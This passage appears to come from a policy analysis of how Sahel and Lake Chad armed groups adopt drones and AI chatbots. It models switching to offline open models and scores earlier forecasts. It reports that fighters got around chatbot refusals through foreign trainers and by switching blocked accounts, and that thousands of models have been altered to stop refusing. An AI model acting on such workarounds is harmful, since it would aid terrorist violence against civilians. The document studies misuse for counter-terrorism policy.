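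The last of these closely matches events in the region. Towns in Burkina Faso dug trenches to stop JNIM's motorcycles, and the Institute for Security Studies suggested that the trenches gave the group a motive to attack from the air. ISWAP also faced trenches in Nigeria and asked a chatbot how to jump them. Each group responded with whatever was most readily available. The conservatism Dolnik describes fits too, since the AI units asked about guns, bombs and vehicles that the factions had used for years.

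Contact with other groups determined when ISWAP adopted both drones and chatbots. ISWAP was running drone trials by 2023, but its first well-documented drone attack came only when Islamic State trainers arrived in late 2024. Chatbot trainers came much sooner after the product appeared, and ASIS International dates their work from around 2023. Part of the difference between the eight-year lag for drones and the one-year lag for chatbots therefore comes from when the Islamic State decided to send trainers, not from the technology.

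JNIM's posters show that an armed group can be slow to adopt even an easy technology. Image generators were cheap, needed no trainer and did not wear out, yet JNIM may have waited almost four years to use them. It had little to gain from them because it already had capable editors and real footage of its victories. The other conditions for adoption cannot make up for a lack of need, which is also the hardest condition for an outsider to see.

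The record covers only four groups, each with different foreign supporters, which is too few to test Horowitz's finding about age. The FLA, the youngest group, advanced fastest with drones, as he would expect. But many of its members had fought in earlier rebellions, and it had Ukrainian instructors, so we cannot tell whether its age, its members' experience or its instructors explain its speed.

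An open model on the group's own computer falls somewhere between a hosted chatbot and a drone in how hard it is to adopt. The model is free and does not run out, but it takes more skill than a chatbot because someone must install it, maintain it and keep the computer powered. ISWAP and JAS would need little organisational change. They have already assigned people and equipment and set rules of access, and HSToday reports Juelich's finding that this makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. As far as anyone knows, JNIM and the FLA would have to start from nothing. The remaining factor is whether the groups need such a model.

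### Whether groups will leave hosted models

Hosted models have served the factions well enough. Former members said the models' refusals were manageable. According to HSToday, trained users asked the foreign trainers for help when a model would not answer, and switched accounts when a provider blocked one or it became risky to use. Semafor was right to describe Boko Haram's AI as mostly closed. It probably wrote "mostly" because of DeepSeek, whose weights are public even if the fighters used only its website.

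A simple comparison shows what would change this. Let *V*_h be the value to the group of an answer from a hosted model and *V*_l the value of one from a model on its own computer. Let *q* be the share of its questions that the hosted model answers in spite of refusals, closed accounts and lost connections, and *m* the burden, for each question, of running its own machine. The group gains by switching when

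*V*_l − *m* > *q* × *V*_h.

While open models trail hosted ones, *V*_l is below *V*_h. A group whose questions nearly all get through, with *q* close to 1, therefore has no reason to switch, however narrow the gap becomes. A narrower gap reduces what the group would lose by switching, but the group has a reason to switch only if *q* falls. Forecasts based on the gap alone leave out *q*, which the providers control.

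Several things could lower *q*. For example, AI companies might look harder for armed groups among their users. Heath (2026) found in *Closing the Gap* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all forbid terrorist use, but none of their frameworks for managing severe risks treats terrorism as its own risk area. He proposes a permanent channel for companies, governments and researchers to share signs of misuse. If it worked, providers would close more of the groups' accounts, and the groups would have more reason to go elsewhere. Closing the accounts would still be useful, because a group forced onto a weaker model that it must run itself is worse off.

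Whole countries can also lose access to a hosted service at once. Heath mentions the temporary export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. He notes that no government is publicly known to have imposed such controls on an AI model because of terrorism, but a cut-off for any other reason would affect a commander in Borno as much as any other user.

A hosted chatbot also needs an internet connection. In a camp without phone masts, that means a satellite terminal, and SpaceX can disable Starlink terminals. GI-TOC says armed groups' reliance on Starlink could give the United States unexpected leverage in Sahelian wars, though it notes that competing services, if they appear, may weaken that leverage. A model stored on a computer keeps working when the connection is cut, so a group that expects a cut-off has a reason to set up a local model in advance.

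Fear of surveillance should also make offline models attractive to a movement that warned its fighters against using mobile phones. BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* reports that an early guide for Islamic State supporters expressed deep concern about privacy and the data that AI services collect. So far, though, convenience has outweighed this concern. Advice over the next two years still pointed readers to hosted services that promised privacy, and ISWAP's trainers relied on software to protect the users of ordinary accounts.

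AI models that don't refuse requests have become much easier to supply. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, counts over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that have been altered so that they no longer refuse, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that making one used to take a senior data scientist but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz sells protection against such misuse, and a $400 laptop can hold only a small model, but more people can now do the work, which lowers *m*.

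Even so, small or old open models would answer much of what the commanders asked. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 129 for GPT-4o. The open-weight model needs a more expensive computer than a $400 laptop, but at least on tests in English it is stronger than anything the AI units could have consulted in 2023.

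A complete move to open models seems less likely than a partial one. An AI unit with several hosted accounts could also keep an open model for questions the hosted models refuse and for days when the terminal is down. This would cost the group little and would not require it to give up anything. It would also be very hard to notice, because the hosted accounts would behave as before.

### How much the absence of reports proves

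A drone attack usually becomes public within days. Chatbot use around Lake Chad took far longer to come out. Juelich reported it in July 2026, 31 to 42 months after a first training session in 2023. In June 2025, GNET judged that African groups' use of AI showed little sophistication, but according to former members, both factions had staffed units working on it at the time. GNET's conclusion was fair given the public evidence, which did not include these units.

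Local models are even harder to detect. The developer has no logs, and NPR points out that the models work without the internet. Based on the chatbot pattern, a Lake Chad group would have begun using one between February 2025 and February 2026. If the news took as long to emerge as it did for chatbots, outsiders would learn of it between September 2027 and August 2029. The wait should be shorter now that researchers know what to ask defectors, but someone must still leave the group first.

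The weight of this silence can be put in numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that some group in the region runs a local model and that none does. Let *d* be the chance that, if one did, the world would have heard by now. After hearing nothing, the analyst should put the probability at

0.5 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.5 × *d*).

If *d* is 0.8, which might suit armed drones, the probability falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If *d* is 0.1, which seems more realistic for a file on a laptop, it falls only to 47 per cent. The starting figure of 50 per cent is arbitrary, but the comparison holds for any other. For JNIM, ISSP and the FLA, *d* is even lower, because nobody has published interviews with their former members about AI.

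Two reports come close to describing local use, but neither documents a case. Small Wars Journal wrote in February 2026 that JNIM "may already" be using offline machine learning to improve its drone strikes. That is hard to reconcile with JNIM's lack of new drone capabilities, and software that helps a drone hold a target differs from a language model that advises a commander. The other report, which has no link to West Africa, concerns a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project found the message, and NPR repeated it. Some websites sell hosted access to models without safeguards, so even if the man was telling the truth, he may not have run a model himself.

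### Scoring the forecasts

In the table below, "contradicted" means that evidence from the region points against a claim, and "untested" means that nobody has the evidence to judge it.

| Forecast | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Terrorists deliver explosives with commercial drones | Supported |
| Brundage, Avin and colleagues | They use products that find their own way or recognise targets | Untested |
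| Broekaert and Clarke | Adoption starts clumsily and then rises sharply | Supported for drones, untested for AI |
| Broekaert and Clarke | AI adds only moderately to ordinary attacks | Untested |
| CSIS | Groups rely on tools already in wide use | Supported |
| CSIS | Decentralised groups with few scientists struggle with advanced technology | Contradicted around Lake Chad |
| CSIS | Less skilled attackers become modestly more competent | Untested |
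| Tech Against Terrorism | Nobody can recall an open model | Supported |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Terrorists could run altered copies offline | Supported as a possibility, untested as a forecast |
| Kempkey and colleagues | People carry skills from one war to another | Supported |
| Kempkey and colleagues | Knowledge of AI has not yet spread in this way | Contradicted around Lake Chad |
| Kempkey and colleagues | AI will not make attacks more severe in the near term | Supported so far |

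Some of the supported claims were easy to get right. The drone scenario of Brundage and colleagues had already happened in Iraq when they published, and it reached the Sahel about seven months after their five-year forecast period ended. CSIS was almost certain to be right that insurgents would use products anyone can buy, and every chatbot the former members named is such a product. AISI agrees with Tech Against Terrorism that releasing a model's weights permanently gives up control of it, but this is true simply because people can keep the copies they download.

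Broekaert and Clarke's four phases could more easily have been proved wrong. JNIM's drone attacks fit the early phases. The first attack killed nobody, and the yearly total then rose from fewer than ten in 2024 to about 80 in 2025. The last phase, a contest with the security services, has hardly begun, since defenders have rarely used dedicated counter-drone equipment. Outsiders cannot follow the phases for AI. The former members describe a group that had instructors from the start, which may have let it skip much of the clumsy early stage, but the former members may also have forgotten that stage.

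Both claims are marked contradicted because of Juelich's interviews, so a reader who distrusts those interviews should mark the claims untested. The claims are also less wrong than "contradicted" suggests. CSIS expected groups without scientists to struggle, and the factions avoided this by limiting chatbot use to their few technical men. Kempkey and colleagues held that only human skill had spread between wars. Foreign trainers did spread skill in person, as the paper described, but it was skill in using AI.

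The forecast about severity is the most useful of the supported claims, because a single event could have refuted it. No group in the region has attempted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons, and the reported uses of AI are all conventional. But the forecast covers catastrophic terrorism anywhere, so a few years in two African war zones are only a weak test of it.

Heath describes two opposing views. Some scholars of terrorism hold that groups use AI in an ad hoc and experimental way, and that the risk is overstated because AI does not meaningfully add to what they do. Others call AI a force multiplier that gives groups dangerous uplift. The record of how groups organise their use of AI fits the second view around Lake Chad, where both factions set up dedicated units, and the first in Mali, where JNIM has produced some posters. Nobody has measured uplift, so the record supports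 neither view on that point. Heath leans towards the force-multiplier view, citing Juelich's study, which did not measure uplift, and Tech Against Terrorism's tests, which measured what models will output.

Better experiments elsewhere would not quickly close this gap in the evidence. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running trials comparing people with and without access to an AI model. Of the 16 trials they discussed, seven looked at worst-case misuse. The median trial had 110 participants, and researchers recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. The experts worried that models change during a trial, that participants differ in how well they use AI, and that the comparison group's ordinary tools keep improving. All three problems are worse for a bomb-maker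 in Borno, who has years of practice, a foreign instructor on call and, in 2026, a much better model than the one he learned on.
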